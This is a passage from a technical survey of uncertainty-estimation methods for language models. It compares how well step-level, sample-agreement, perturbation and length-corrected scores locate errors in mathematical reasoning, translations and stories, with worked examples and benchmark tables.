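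On GSM8K, using sentence embeddings instead of the entailment model to measure similarity lowered AUROC to between 0.35 and 0.53. "17 × 24 = 398" and "17 × 24 = 408" differ by only two digits, so their embeddings are probably almost identical, although only the second is true.

Word entropy was close to chance or worse in all six cases, even though Zhu and colleagues found higher average entropy in invalid segments. Propagated errors may be part of the reason.

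Selecting solutions by their right answers creates another difficulty, because a right answer doesn't guarantee sound working. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) measured how often at least one of several attempts succeeds on problems from AIME 2024, an American competition. It tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on whether its answers were right. When the reasoning had to be correct as well, the success rate was much lower and levelled off as the number of attempts approached 64. If many solutions reach the right number through the same unjustified leap, matching will give that leap high confidence.

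A user with a new problem doesn't know the right answer, so Liu and colleagues also tried treating the majority answer as correct. They tested this on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. For Phi-4-reasoning, the majority solutions overlapped about 80 per cent with the correct ones, and AUROC barely changed, from 0.662 to 0.661. For Llama, the overlap was only 28 per cent, and AUROC fell from 0.647 to 0.573. The step scores were therefore less reliable for the model that made more mistakes.

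On MoreHopQA, showing a model its earlier reasoning with a score on each step raised the success rate of a second attempt by up to 13.5 per cent over just telling it that the answer was wrong. This is evidence that the ranking is useful, but the scores shouldn't be treated as probabilities. GIBS had an expected calibration error of 0.27 to 0.41 on MATH, although the paper describes the scores as well calibrated.

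### Perturbing the model's input

Scoring a solution on its own, instead of comparing it with others, can avoid the bias against unusual routes. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, slightly disturb the embeddings of all the words in the question and the solution, then measure how much the probability of each word in the solution changes. The idea is that a firmly supported word should keep its probability, while a word that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives may lose some.

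The main example is a puzzle in which players swap positions. Alice, the right midfielder, trades places with Claire, but the model writes that Claire is now left midfielder. It gave the wrong word, "left", a probability of 0.773. Later it gave "At" a probability of only 0.252 at the start of a sentence, because "After" or "Now" would have worked as well. A score based on raw probabilities would therefore flag the harmless "At" rather than the incorrect "left". After a small perturbation, the probability of "At" drops only to 0.248, while "left" drops to 0.696 and the correct word, "right", rises from 0.222 to 0.295.

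There are two versions. The random one adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the embeddings $\mathbf{H}$ twenty times and measures how much the logarithm of the probability varies. The adversarial one shifts every embedding slightly in a direction that makes the whole response less likely, giving $\hat{\mathbf{H}}$, and measures the fall:

$$u_{\text{rand}}(x_t) = \mathrm{Var}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[\log P(x_t \mid \mathbf{H}+\varepsilon)\bigr], \qquad u_{\text{adv}}(x_t) = \log P(x_t \mid \mathbf{H}) - \log P(x_t \mid \hat{\mathbf{H}})$$

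In both formulas, only the words before $x_t$ affect its probability. Each sentence counts as a step and takes the score of its most sensitive word. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adversarial version added 0.28 seconds to an average response time of 12.79 seconds.

Wen and colleagues collected 300 flawed solutions to MATH problems from each model and had GPT-5.6 mark the first wrong step in each solution. Human checkers reviewed 180 responses, including some to logic puzzles, and agreed with GPT-5.6's choice 93.9 per cent of the time. The table shows how often that step was among the most uncertain 10 per cent and 20 per cent of sentences.

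| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 45%, 59% | 35%, 52% | 34%, 50% |
| Random perturbation | 40%, 54% | 33%, 50% | 31%, 50% |
| Claim Conditioned Probability | 20%, 35% | 31%, 50% | 21%, 34% |
| Highest word entropy in the sentence | 20%, 34% | 23%, 41% | 14%, 24% |
| Graph of claims across samples | 21%, 28% | 20%, 32% | 15%, 21% |

Checking 10 or 20 per cent of sentences at random would find the first error roughly 10 or 20 per cent of the time, so the graph method that works well on biographies is of little use here. Wen and colleagues note that it also flags the steps after the first error. Perturbation is clearly better than Claim Conditioned Probability for Llama and Mistral, but for Qwen its lead is within the margin of error, about six points either way. Even in the best case, a reader who checked a fifth of the sentences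 would miss the first error four times in ten.

The same team ran a smaller test on newer models, with 100 flawed responses each from gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen3.5 model to graduate-level science questions. The top tenth of sentences contained the first error in 32 per cent of the gpt-oss-20b responses and 36 per cent of the Qwen3.5 responses, compared with 23 and 30 per cent for Claim Conditioned Probability. With so few responses, the margin of error is about nine points, so these gains are less certain.

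All of these solutions contained an error, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. Wen and colleagues suggest using agreement between samples to find doubtful answers, then using perturbation scores to decide which steps to inspect. They don't intend these scores to detect flawed solutions. The scores aren't probabilities of error and may not be comparable between questions.

In a test of this, GPT-5.6 inspected the flagged steps and suggested corrections on problems where no answer had more than 70 per cent agreement. With majority voting, Llama got 43 per cent of 100 precalculus problems right. Inspecting the top tenth of steps raised this to 51 per cent when the steps were selected by adversarial perturbation, but left it at 43 per cent when they were selected by raw probability. Both methods reached 54 per cent when GPT-5.6 inspected the top fifth. The choice of score therefore matters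 most when there is time to check only a few steps.

Perturbation can also identify steps that were right only by chance. In doubtful solutions without an error, Wen and colleagues regenerated each flagged step ten times from the text before it. In the most doubtful tenth of Llama's solutions on MATH, the riskiest step went wrong in 31 per cent of the new attempts on average, compared with 22 per cent for steps chosen by raw probability. A benchmark that labels steps only as right or wrong would count a warning about such a step as a false alarm.

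The order reverses on biographies, where the graph of claims had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.89 and perturbation had 0.58 to 0.68. Wen and colleagues suggest that an invented fact has little connection to the text before it, so perturbing that text has little effect. A reasoning step does depend on earlier text, and an error in one may appear in only one sample among many. How well a method finds errors in biographies is therefore a poor guide to how well it will find them in mathematics.

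### Uncertainty heads and trained verifiers

The signals so far need no step labels. With labels, developers can train a small add-on, often called an uncertainty head, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a step is wrong. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a closely related predictor that reads the activity of the model's attention heads. Its scores guide the model towards more reliable steps as it writes, which also improved results for distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* describes a method that maps how a model's internal components contributed to a step, then trains a classifier on the shape of that map, which differs between correct and incorrect steps.

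Theron's experiment, where stated confidence stayed near its usual level at the first error, left open whether the model had any internal information about the error. These results bear on that question. If a simple predictor can find errors from a model's internal activity, that activity contains some information about them, even when the model's stated percentage doesn't reflect it. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) cites earlier evidence of this for single statements and looks for the same information in the internal states of reasoning models.

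A process reward model does a similar job using only the text of a solution, so it can also check work from closed models, whereas an uncertainty head needs access to the internals of the model it was trained on. But the process reward model takes more resources. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2025) describes trained verifiers as resource-intensive, including the one trained on the PRM800K labels. An uncertainty head reuses activity that the model has already computed, so it adds little computation once trained.

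Labels may become less of an obstacle. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a verifier trained without step labels or known answers. The method inserts "correct" and "incorrect" markers between the steps of a solution and uses the probabilities a language model gives those markers to estimate where the first error lies. It then trains the verifier on these estimates. The trained verifier was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than a language-model judge at locating first errors. That comparison doesn't show whether it would beat an uncertainty head, because the two would need to be tested on the same solutions.

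A verifier's judgments are also uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* measures this uncertainty by having the verifier write several separate critiques of a step and computing the entropy of their verdicts. If seven of ten critiques accept the step and three reject it, the entropy is 0.61 nats. High entropy is a reason to get a second opinion on the step.

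### Errors inside long answers

Amit and colleagues avoid labelling mistakes in SALT by using a program to compute the one correct output for each task. Two of the six main tasks are matrix calculations. The others are predicting the output of computer code, deducing truth values from logical formulas, translating DNA letters and listing all the words of a given kind in a passage. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one, either item by item (such as each number in a matrix) or line by line (such as each row). The results cover more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax M2.5.

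SALT evaluates only the final output and ignores any reasoning before it, so it tests whether an uncertainty score can find the wrong numbers in a finished matrix, not the wrong step in a derivation. Existing scores do this poorly. When Amit and colleagues compared items only within the same answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, which ranges from slightly worse than guessing to moderately useful.

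The strict marking may explain some of this. Items have to appear in the right position, so if a model leaves out one number, every number after it can be marked wrong even if the model calculated it correctly. A sensible confidence score would not be low for all of those numbers. Amit and colleagues found that aligning the items more flexibly changed the results for some tasks.

When the researchers pooled the items or lines from all answers, the scores were clearly better at ranking whole lines than single items. This ranking is useful for deciding which rows to recheck, though a score can also do well on pooled data just by detecting hard problems. The best score for ranking was the sum of the logarithms of a unit's word probabilities, which falls as the unit gets longer. Large matrices have long rows and are harder to calculate, so some of the improvement may come from length, as it did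 for the probability of the whole response.

As in Li and colleagues' tests, scores from word probabilities did better than stated confidence on both ranking and calibration. Sorting the scores into bins and replacing each score with its bin's observed accuracy gave the best calibration. But this made the ranking worse, because every item in a bin gets the same score. A system that both filters items and reports probabilities may therefore need to keep two versions of each score.

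SALT ranked the uncertainty scores in a fairly similar order to AIME problems, with a correlation of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE when SALT used whole lines. Agreement was weak on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. SALT is a reasonable guide to which score to use for competition answers, but AIME answers are single numbers, so the comparison doesn't cover the steps that lead to them.

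### More accurate but harder to check

Amit and colleagues also compared models that answer directly with versions of the same architecture and size that reason first, because they were either prompted or trained to. Reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78.2 per cent and reduced ECE by 60.8 per cent, but lowered AUROC by 23.3 per cent. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.75 would fall to about 0.58. Prompting had modest effects in both directions, while models trained to reason had the largest gains in accuracy and the largest falls in AUROC.

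Reasoning improves calibration mostly by improving accuracy. Models tend to be overconfident, so getting more items right brings their accuracy closer to their confidence. Once Amit and colleagues accounted for the gain in accuracy, they found no significant further effect of reasoning on calibration (p = 0.567).

They conclude that reasoning makes models less able to distinguish their own errors. The result supports only the narrower claim that the probabilities of the final output become less informative. A model that has already worked out a matrix in its reasoning only has to copy it, so it gives a wrong number about the same probability as a right one. The attention-chain method tries to solve this problem for single answers. If the model was uncertain between two values while reasoning, the word probabilities in the reasoning may still show it, but SALT doesn't examine them.

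This finding matters because developers increasingly use reasoning models for difficult mathematics, and users may see only the final output. These users can still sample several complete answers and compare them number by number, since each new attempt repeats the reasoning as well as the copying. SALT's main comparison covers only word probabilities and stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether agreement between samples is more reliable than either when models reason.

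## Translation: many correct outputs and no separate claims

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, and a program can tell whether two solutions agree on it. A sentence has many correct translations, and two translators may disagree about whether a pair of them means the same thing. Truth is also the wrong standard, because a faithful translation of a false sentence is a correct translation. (The DNA "translation" task in SALT is no evidence about human languages.)

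### What claim decomposition misses

Suppose a German notice tells patients that a doctor's practice is closed on Friday, that they should dial 112 in an emergency, and that Dr Weber will be back on Monday. It ends "Sie ruft Sie dann an", which means "She will call you then". A model translates it as "The practice is closed on Friday. Dr Weber will be back on Monday. He will call you then."

Claim decomposition would produce three claims from this translation. A checker can't verify them in an encyclopedia and has to compare each one with the German instead. The first two match. The third has the right action but the wrong pronoun. If the decomposer makes that claim self-contained by rewriting it as "Dr Weber will call the patient", it removes the error before anyone scores it.

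The missing emergency number is a more serious mistake, but an omission leaves no claim to score. If the model had also left out the last sentence, every remaining claim would be correct. A developer could catch the omission by also splitting the German into parts and checking whether the English conveys each one, but "dial 112" is an instruction, so it would still be neither true nor false.

Sentences in a translation also depend on one another. English "you" can become the formal "Sie" or the informal "du" in German. Either may be fine in the first sentence, but switching from "Sie" to "du" for the same reader is a mistake. A contract that calls the same person "the tenant" in one clause and "the lessee" in another has a similar fault, because a reader may think they are different people. Each sentence is acceptable on its own, so scoring sentences separately misses the problem. Consistency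 can also hide errors. Once a model has wrongly written "He will call you", "his number" becomes a likely continuation, just as 340 did after the wrong product of 398.

Translation quality also comes in degrees. "Practice shut Friday" gives the right information in a tone the doctor might not want. Marking it correct ignores the tone, and marking it wrong treats the tone as being as serious an error as the missing emergency number.

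### Paraphrase, register and ambiguity

When a sentence has several good translations, a model divides its probability among them. Suppose the model refers to the doctor's workplace as a "practice" with probability 0.40, a "surgery" with 0.35, a "clinic" with 0.20, and something else with 0.05. It then continues with "is closed" (0.5), "will be closed" (0.3) or "remains closed" (0.2). The most likely combination has a probability of only 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, and the rest of the sentence can lower it further. An uncertainty score of 1 minus the probability would be at least 0.80 for a correct translation, even if the model were certain about the day.

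Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping translations that entail each other. All the usual wordings of the notice would fall into one group, which suits a reader who only needs the facts. But "We regret that we are unable to offer you a place" and "Sorry, we can't take you" would probably also share a group. If a model used each style for half its translations of a university's letter, semantic entropy would be zero, although half the translations would be unsuitable to send.

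Variation in meaning isn't always a sign of error either. The German sentence "Wir treffen uns an der Bank" can mean that we are meeting at the bank or at the bench. If six of ten sampled translations have "bank" and four have "bench", the entropy is

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 0.67 \text{ nats}$$

With no further context, all ten translations are acceptable. If the previous sentence were about withdrawing money, the four translations with "bench" would probably be wrong, but the entropy would still be 0.67. If all ten used "bank" when the writer meant a bench, the entropy would be zero.

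Researchers often call variety among correct outputs aleatoric uncertainty, and a model's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, consider this division too crude for language models and treat ambiguity in the input as a separate source of uncertainty. In translation, more training could help a model that doesn't know the word "Bank", but only the writer or more context can settle which meaning is intended when the sentence is ambiguous. A system that rejected all uncertain translations would treat both cases alike.

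### The prediction rejection ratio

AUROC needs each output to be either correct or wrong. Most studies of uncertainty in translation instead use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which works with quality scores on a scale. It measures how much the average quality of the remaining translations improves as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, define it as

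$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unc}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}$$

Each AUC is the area under a curve of average quality against the share of translations rejected. The three curves differ in whether translations are rejected by uncertainty score, at random, or in the ideal order, from worst to best. A PRR of 1 means the uncertainty score ordered the translations perfectly, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative value means it did worse than chance.

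Suppose four translations have quality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and we reject the most uncertain first, which removes the 0.7, then the 0.4, then the 0.8.

| Translations rejected | Average quality, by uncertainty | Average quality, ideal order | Average quality, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

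The gains over random order add up to 0.35 for the uncertainty score and 0.45 for the ideal order, so PRR is 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78.

PRR measures only ranking. Calibration also needs a new definition when quality is a matter of degree. Vashurin and colleagues define it as agreement between a confidence score and the expected quality of the output. They use labelled examples to fit a curve that converts each uncertainty score into a quality estimate. The curve always falls as uncertainty rises, so the ranking stays the same. A confidence of 0.85 then means outputs with similar uncertainty had an average quality of about 0.85. This gave better calibration than rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1, but the researchers pooled translation with other tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the method works for translation alone.

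### What the benchmark found

The benchmark covers French-to-English translation from WMT14 and German-to-English from WMT19. WMT is an annual translation competition that publishes source texts with human reference translations. Vashurin and colleagues used 2,000 examples from each set and two base models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B.

Two models measured translation quality. COMET is trained to predict how people would rate a translation. AlignScore, designed to check factual consistency, here compares the meaning of the translation with that of the reference. The table shows PRR for French first, then German.

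| Uncertainty score | Stable LM, COMET | Stable LM, AlignScore | Mistral, COMET | Mistral, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole translation | 0.34, 0.50 | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.31, 0.45 | 0.08, 0.12 |
| Average word entropy | 0.37, 0.42 | 0.08, 0.10 | 0.42, 0.51 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Claim Conditioned Probability | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.11, 0.12 | 0.30, 0.39 | 0.09, 0.13 |
| Entropy over samples, not grouped | 0.34, 0.43 | 0.10, 0.08 | 0.27, 0.36 | 0.06, 0.11 |
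| Semantic entropy | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.27, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.15 |
| Number of meaning groups | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.04, 0.09 |
| SAR | 0.44, 0.50 | 0.09, 0.15 | 0.34, 0.48 | 0.13, 0.18 |
| Average entailment between samples | 0.29, 0.41 | 0.21, 0.31 | 0.22, 0.34 | 0.22, 0.29 |
| Model's own verdict on its translation | 0.14, 0.09 | 0.10, 0.03 | 0.12, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.01 |

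SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) combines the probabilities of sampled outputs according to how similar the outputs are, and gives less weight to words that add little to the meaning.

Several scores are informative about translation quality as measured by COMET, but none comes close to ranking translations in the ideal order. Asking the model whether its translation is correct worked poorly, as stated confidence did in mathematics.

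Grouping translations by meaning helped little. Semantic entropy improved on the ungrouped version by at most 0.04 with COMET and 0.05 with AlignScore, and the number of meaning groups was almost useless on its own. Claim Conditioned Probability, which discounts alternative wordings, did no better with COMET than the plain probability of the translation. These methods don't solve the paraphrase problem for whole sentences.

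### Measuring similarity instead of forming groups

*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) offers an explanation of why grouping works poorly. Longer outputs are more likely to differ in some detail, so the entailment model puts many of them in separate groups. If ten samples form ten groups, entropy based on group sizes is 2.30 nats, whether the translations are nearly identical or completely different.

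Their method, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), therefore skips the grouping and measures the similarity between every pair of samples. With $n$ samples and $f(a_i, a_j)$ for the similarity of two of them, each sample first gets a total $S_i$ for its similarity to the whole set. The score is the average of the logarithms of these totals, with the sign reversed:

$$S_i = e^{f(a_i,a_1)/\tau} + \dots + e^{f(a_i,a_n)/\tau}, \qquad \mathrm{SNNE} = -\,\frac{\ln S_1 + \dots + \ln S_n}{n}$$

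The setting $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. If three translations fall into three separate groups, with $\tau$ set to 1 and each translation's similarity to itself also 1, entropy over the groups is 1.10 however similar the translations are to each other. SNNE is −1.97 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8 and −1.64 if every pair has a similarity of 0.2, so it correctly indicates more uncertainty when the translations are less similar.

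Nguyen and colleagues tested translation with one small model, Phi-3-mini, on the German-English and French-English sets from WMT14. They generated one translation to judge and ten more to estimate its uncertainty. The table shows PRR averaged over the two language pairs, for two measures of translation quality. ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that the translation and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come between them. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, so it gives some credit for synonyms.

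| Uncertainty score | PRR with ROUGE-L | PRR with BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNNE, similarity from ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| SNNE, similarity from sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| SNNE, similarity from entailment | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Average word overlap between samples | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Entropy over samples, not grouped | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.57 | 0.70 |

SNNE beat semantic entropy by 0.06 and 0.05, but word overlap scored within 0.02 of SNNE. SNNE's margin of error was up to 0.02, so its advantage over word overlap is uncertain. Grouping by meaning made plain entropy perform worse here.

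The main version of the score and one measure of quality both use ROUGE-L. This overlap can't explain the whole gain, because the version with sentence embeddings did almost as well. A more basic problem is that ROUGE-L gives a correct translation a lower score if its wording differs from the reference. When a sentence has an obvious translation, the samples will tend to be similar and to match the reference closely. Some of the apparent success at predicting quality may therefore come from predicting how standard the wording is.

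### When the quality measure decides the winner

In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, changing the quality measure changed which uncertainty method performed best, even though the translations and uncertainty scores stayed the same. With COMET as the quality measure, average word entropy performed best on Mistral's translations, with a PRR of 0.42 for French and 0.51 for German, while average entailment between samples reached only 0.22 and 0.34. With AlignScore, entailment reached 0.22 and 0.29, and word entropy only 0.14 and 0.15.

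Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain how this kind of reversal can happen. An automatic quality measure makes mistakes, and their effect depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty score. Suppose they are unrelated. Let $a$ be the share of outputs marked correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. The researchers' formula for the measured AUROC then simplifies to

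$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a+b-1)\bigl(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Both scores look worse than they are, but the better one still ranks higher.

The order can change when the same property affects both the correctness measure's mistakes and the uncertainty score. Length is the main example, because an output's total probability falls as it gets longer, and some word-overlap measures wrongly reject long answers. Whenever such a measure rejects a correct long answer, a probability-based score is credited for rating that answer as uncertain.

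Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven quality measures, using four models and four question-answering datasets. The ranking of the scores changed with the quality measure. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive under several quality measures based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The language-model judges, which the researchers define to include AlignScore, agreed most closely with human ratings of 450 answers.

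This doesn't settle the disagreement between COMET and AlignScore. Santilli and colleagues expect similar problems in translation, but they left it out because even people find it hard to judge correctness objectively there. AlignScore's training includes entailment data, and the scores that did best when measured against it use an entailment model to compare samples, so AlignScore and those scores may make similar mistakes. Alternatively, AlignScore may detect changes in meaning well while COMET gives more weight to fluency. Human ratings of the same translations would show which explanation is right.

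### Correcting for length

Length strongly affects uncertainty scores for translations. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this on eight WMT sets, all into English, with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B. Uncertainty computed from a translation's total probability rose with length. Averaging over words was meant to remove this effect but reversed it, so shorter translations tended to look more uncertain.

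Their correction fits a straight line that predicts uncertainty $u$ from the length $|y|$ of the translation, then subtracts the prediction:

$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - (\alpha\,|y| + \beta)$$

Suppose uncertainty scores average 8 for 20-word translations and 16 for 40-word ones. After subtracting the average for its length, a 20-word translation that scored 10 gets +2, and a 40-word translation that scored 15 gets −1. The shorter translation now ranks as more uncertain because its score was above average for its length.

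Vashurin and colleagues used COMET to measure quality and compared the best uncorrected score with the best length-corrected one for each model and dataset. Correction raised PRR in 23 of 24 cases and left it unchanged in the other. Average PRR rose from 0.47 to 0.55 for Llama, by 0.04 for Gemma and by 0.05 for EuroLLM. Correction helped total probability most, adding 0.09 on average, and did not improve word overlap between samples, which already depended little on length.

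The method needs no quality labels for translation because it assumes that quality doesn't depend on length. The paper's figures cast some doubt on this. COMET scores fell significantly with length in 15 of the 24 cases, although most of the slopes were small. The steepest was on the German set from WMT19, where Llama's longer translations got lower COMET scores but also had lower average word entropy, so they looked more certain.

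On the Russian set from WMT19, COMET scores fell slightly with length for all three models, while scores from XCOMET, a related measure, rose. Whether a length correction removes a distortion or useful information therefore depends partly on the quality measure. The improvement in ranking is good evidence that the correction is useful when COMET measures quality, but weaker evidence that it finds the translations a human editor would reject.

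### Old test sets

The WMT sets in these studies date from 2014 and 2019, and the references have been public since then, so the models may have seen some of them during training. A model would probably reproduce a memorised translation with high confidence and match the reference closely, which would make its uncertainty scores look better than they would on new text.

Researchers have kept using these sets partly because they come with the available software. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced the toolkit behind the benchmark, used the German and French sets from WMT14 to test Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. Nguyen and colleagues took their translation data from LM-Polygraph. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) extends the same toolkit with a method that combines a model's confidence with the consistency of its samples, and tests it on translation, among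 other tasks.

All the results reported here are for translation into English, by models with at most 12 billion parameters. The test passages are mostly short, and outputs in the benchmark average about 33 words or word pieces. These tests can't show whether a score would detect a switch from "Sie" to "du" three pages into a letter, or a contract that uses two names for one party.

More recent work hasn't filled the gap. Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty methods on newer models in 2026, but only on general-knowledge questions, mathematics and code. Two methods based on similarity between samples did best overall. The LM-Polygraph benchmark included versions of both, and they did well on translation when the translations were scored with AlignScore but not with COMET. Their success on the other tasks therefore may not carry over to translation.

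### Methods built for translation

Before language models became common, translation researchers called part of this problem quality estimation, which means predicting how good a translation is without a reference translation. Some methods use only the translating system's own signals, such as average word entropy and word overlap between samples. Both measures come from work that Fomicheva and colleagues published in 2020. Other methods use a separate model, trained on human ratings, that reads the source and the translation together.

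A trained estimator can use the source to detect that the emergency number is missing. An uncertainty score can't do this if the model confidently omits the number every time. But the estimator may be unreliable for languages or subjects with few human ratings, where the translating model's uncertainty may still be informative.

Error-span methods mark which words are wrong and how serious each mistake is, so an editor can see what to fix, which a single score for the whole text doesn't show. In one common version of the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme, which human annotators use, a minor error adds 1 point to the penalty and a major error adds 5. If annotators judged the pronoun in the notice a major error and an awkward phrase elsewhere a minor one, the penalty would be 6 points. XCOMET predicts such spans along with an overall score.

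Spans suit translation better than claims do. A span can cover one pronoun or a whole clause, and annotators judge it in context and rate how severe the error is. Omissions are still awkward because the translation contains no words to mark, so the scheme has to let annotators mark the missing passage in the source.

Question-based checks test whether a translation has kept the information in the source. AskQE (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) generates questions about the source, answers them from the source and from a translation of the output back into the source language, and compares the answers. For the notice, the question "What number should patients dial in an emergency?" would get the answer "112" from the German but no answer from the English version. Someone who can't read the target language can use this method to check a translation, though the back-translation can add errors or hide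 existing ones.

TREQA, which Fernandes and colleagues also introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to whole paragraphs. It tests how well comprehension questions about the source or a reference can be answered from the translation. Longer passages make it possible to ask who "she" is or whether the tenant and the lessee are the same person. Neither method would reliably detect a change of tone, because a rude letter and a polite one can support the same answers.

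Farquhar and colleagues generated questions from claims to test the model's knowledge. Here, the answers have to come from the text, so mismatched answers suggest that the translation differs from the source.

A fair comparison between these methods and uncertainty scores would need human judgements. A comparison based on COMET would probably favour trained quality estimators, because many of them learn from the same kinds of human ratings as COMET.

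## Creative writing: variation without error

Many different poems would satisfy a request for a poem about the sea, and unlike a translation, none of them has to be faithful to a source text. Disagreement between samples is therefore not a sign of error.

Semantic entropy and support frequency measure how much a model repeats itself, not how good its poems are. Ten poems with ten different meanings have a semantic entropy of about 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten samples, yet none of them is wrong. If all ten are the same sonnet with a few words changed, the entropy is close to zero, but the sonnet may still be poor. Support frequency has the same problem, because nine poems about storms and harbours give no support to a line about a lighthouse in the tenth.

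### What a checker can still test

Some parts of a creative text can still be right or wrong. A program can count the lines of a sonnet or the words of a story. A novel set in wartime London can get a real date wrong. A story can also contradict itself, because the rest of the text must stay consistent with an invented premise even though the premise is untrue.

Suppose a user asks for a realistic story of at most 80 words, and a model writes this:

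> Ilvane, a harbour city, has forty bridges. In the first storm of winter, Tomas the bridge-keeper drowned, and the whole city came to his funeral. His daughter Ana took over his post. In April, the first ship of the year came in from Lisbon, the capital of Portugal. Tomas raised the bridge, waved to the captain and went home to supper.

The story has 61 words, so it meets the limit. Its main claims fare very differently depending on what a checker compares them with.

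| Claim | Compared with an encyclopedia | Compared with the story |
|---|---|---|
| Ilvane is a harbour city with forty bridges | No such city | Established here |
| Tomas, the bridge-keeper, drowned in winter | Nothing to compare | Established here |
| His daughter Ana took over his post | Nothing to compare | Consistent |
| Lisbon is the capital of Portugal | True | Consistent |
| Tomas raised the bridge in April | Nothing to compare | Contradicts his death |

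A claim checker built for biographies flags the invented city but misses that the bridge-keeper is already dead when he raises the bridge. Read alone, that last claim is unremarkable, since raising bridges is a bridge-keeper's job.

Resampling doesn't help either. Another attempt at the story will probably have a different city and different characters, so nearly every claim about Ilvane gets a support frequency of zero, whether or not it is consistent. Asking about a claim in a separate session exposed invented professions in biographies, but it fails here because the separate session leaves out the story, which is the only evidence for answering a question like "Is Tomas alive in April?"

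A suitable checker has to treat the earlier sentences as premises, as the step checkers for mathematics do. It also has to account for the story's genre, because in a ghost story Tomas's return could be central to the plot.

### Truth inside a story

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, turn this into a definition. They borrow from the philosopher David Lewis the idea that a statement can be true in the world of a story, as it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lived on Baker Street. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of statements that a story $f$ presents as true, a statement $\phi$ in that set is a continuity error when the others imply its opposite:

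$$\mathrm{True}(f,\ \mathcal{F}\setminus\{\phi\}) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{True}(f,\ \neg\phi)$$

A fuller version adds the reader's background beliefs. Tomas's story needs one of these, because it never says that the drowned stay dead.

The definition applies in both directions, because if he died in winter, he didn't raise the bridge in April, and if he raised it in April, he didn't die in winter. Logic alone doesn't determine which sentence to change, so claim-level scoring can't single out one claim as wrong. Deleting the death would remove the contradiction but leave the funeral and Ana's new post unexplained.

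To test whether models can find such errors, Sclar and colleagues took a fact from the first act of a human-written story and had a language model rewrite the story with that fact reversed. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. Annotators confirmed a contradiction in 207 of about 300 of these stories, and the researchers added 207 unaltered stories. A checker had to decide whether each story contained an error and, if so, find the faulty passage and the passage it contradicted. A second set contained 200 longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words.

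| Checker | Short stories: error or not | Short stories: error located | Long stories: error or not | Long stories: error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment between sentence pairs | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |

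The columns for locating errors also give credit for recognising a sound story, which is why always answering "no error" scores about 0.5.

The first row matters most for uncertainty scoring, because support frequency, semantic entropy and Claim Conditioned Probability all rely on entailment models. Comparing sentences in pairs produced many false alarms, since two sentences can seem to conflict until a third explains them. Similarly, "Tomas drowned" and "Tomas raised the bridge" would seem to conflict even if the second described the previous summer.

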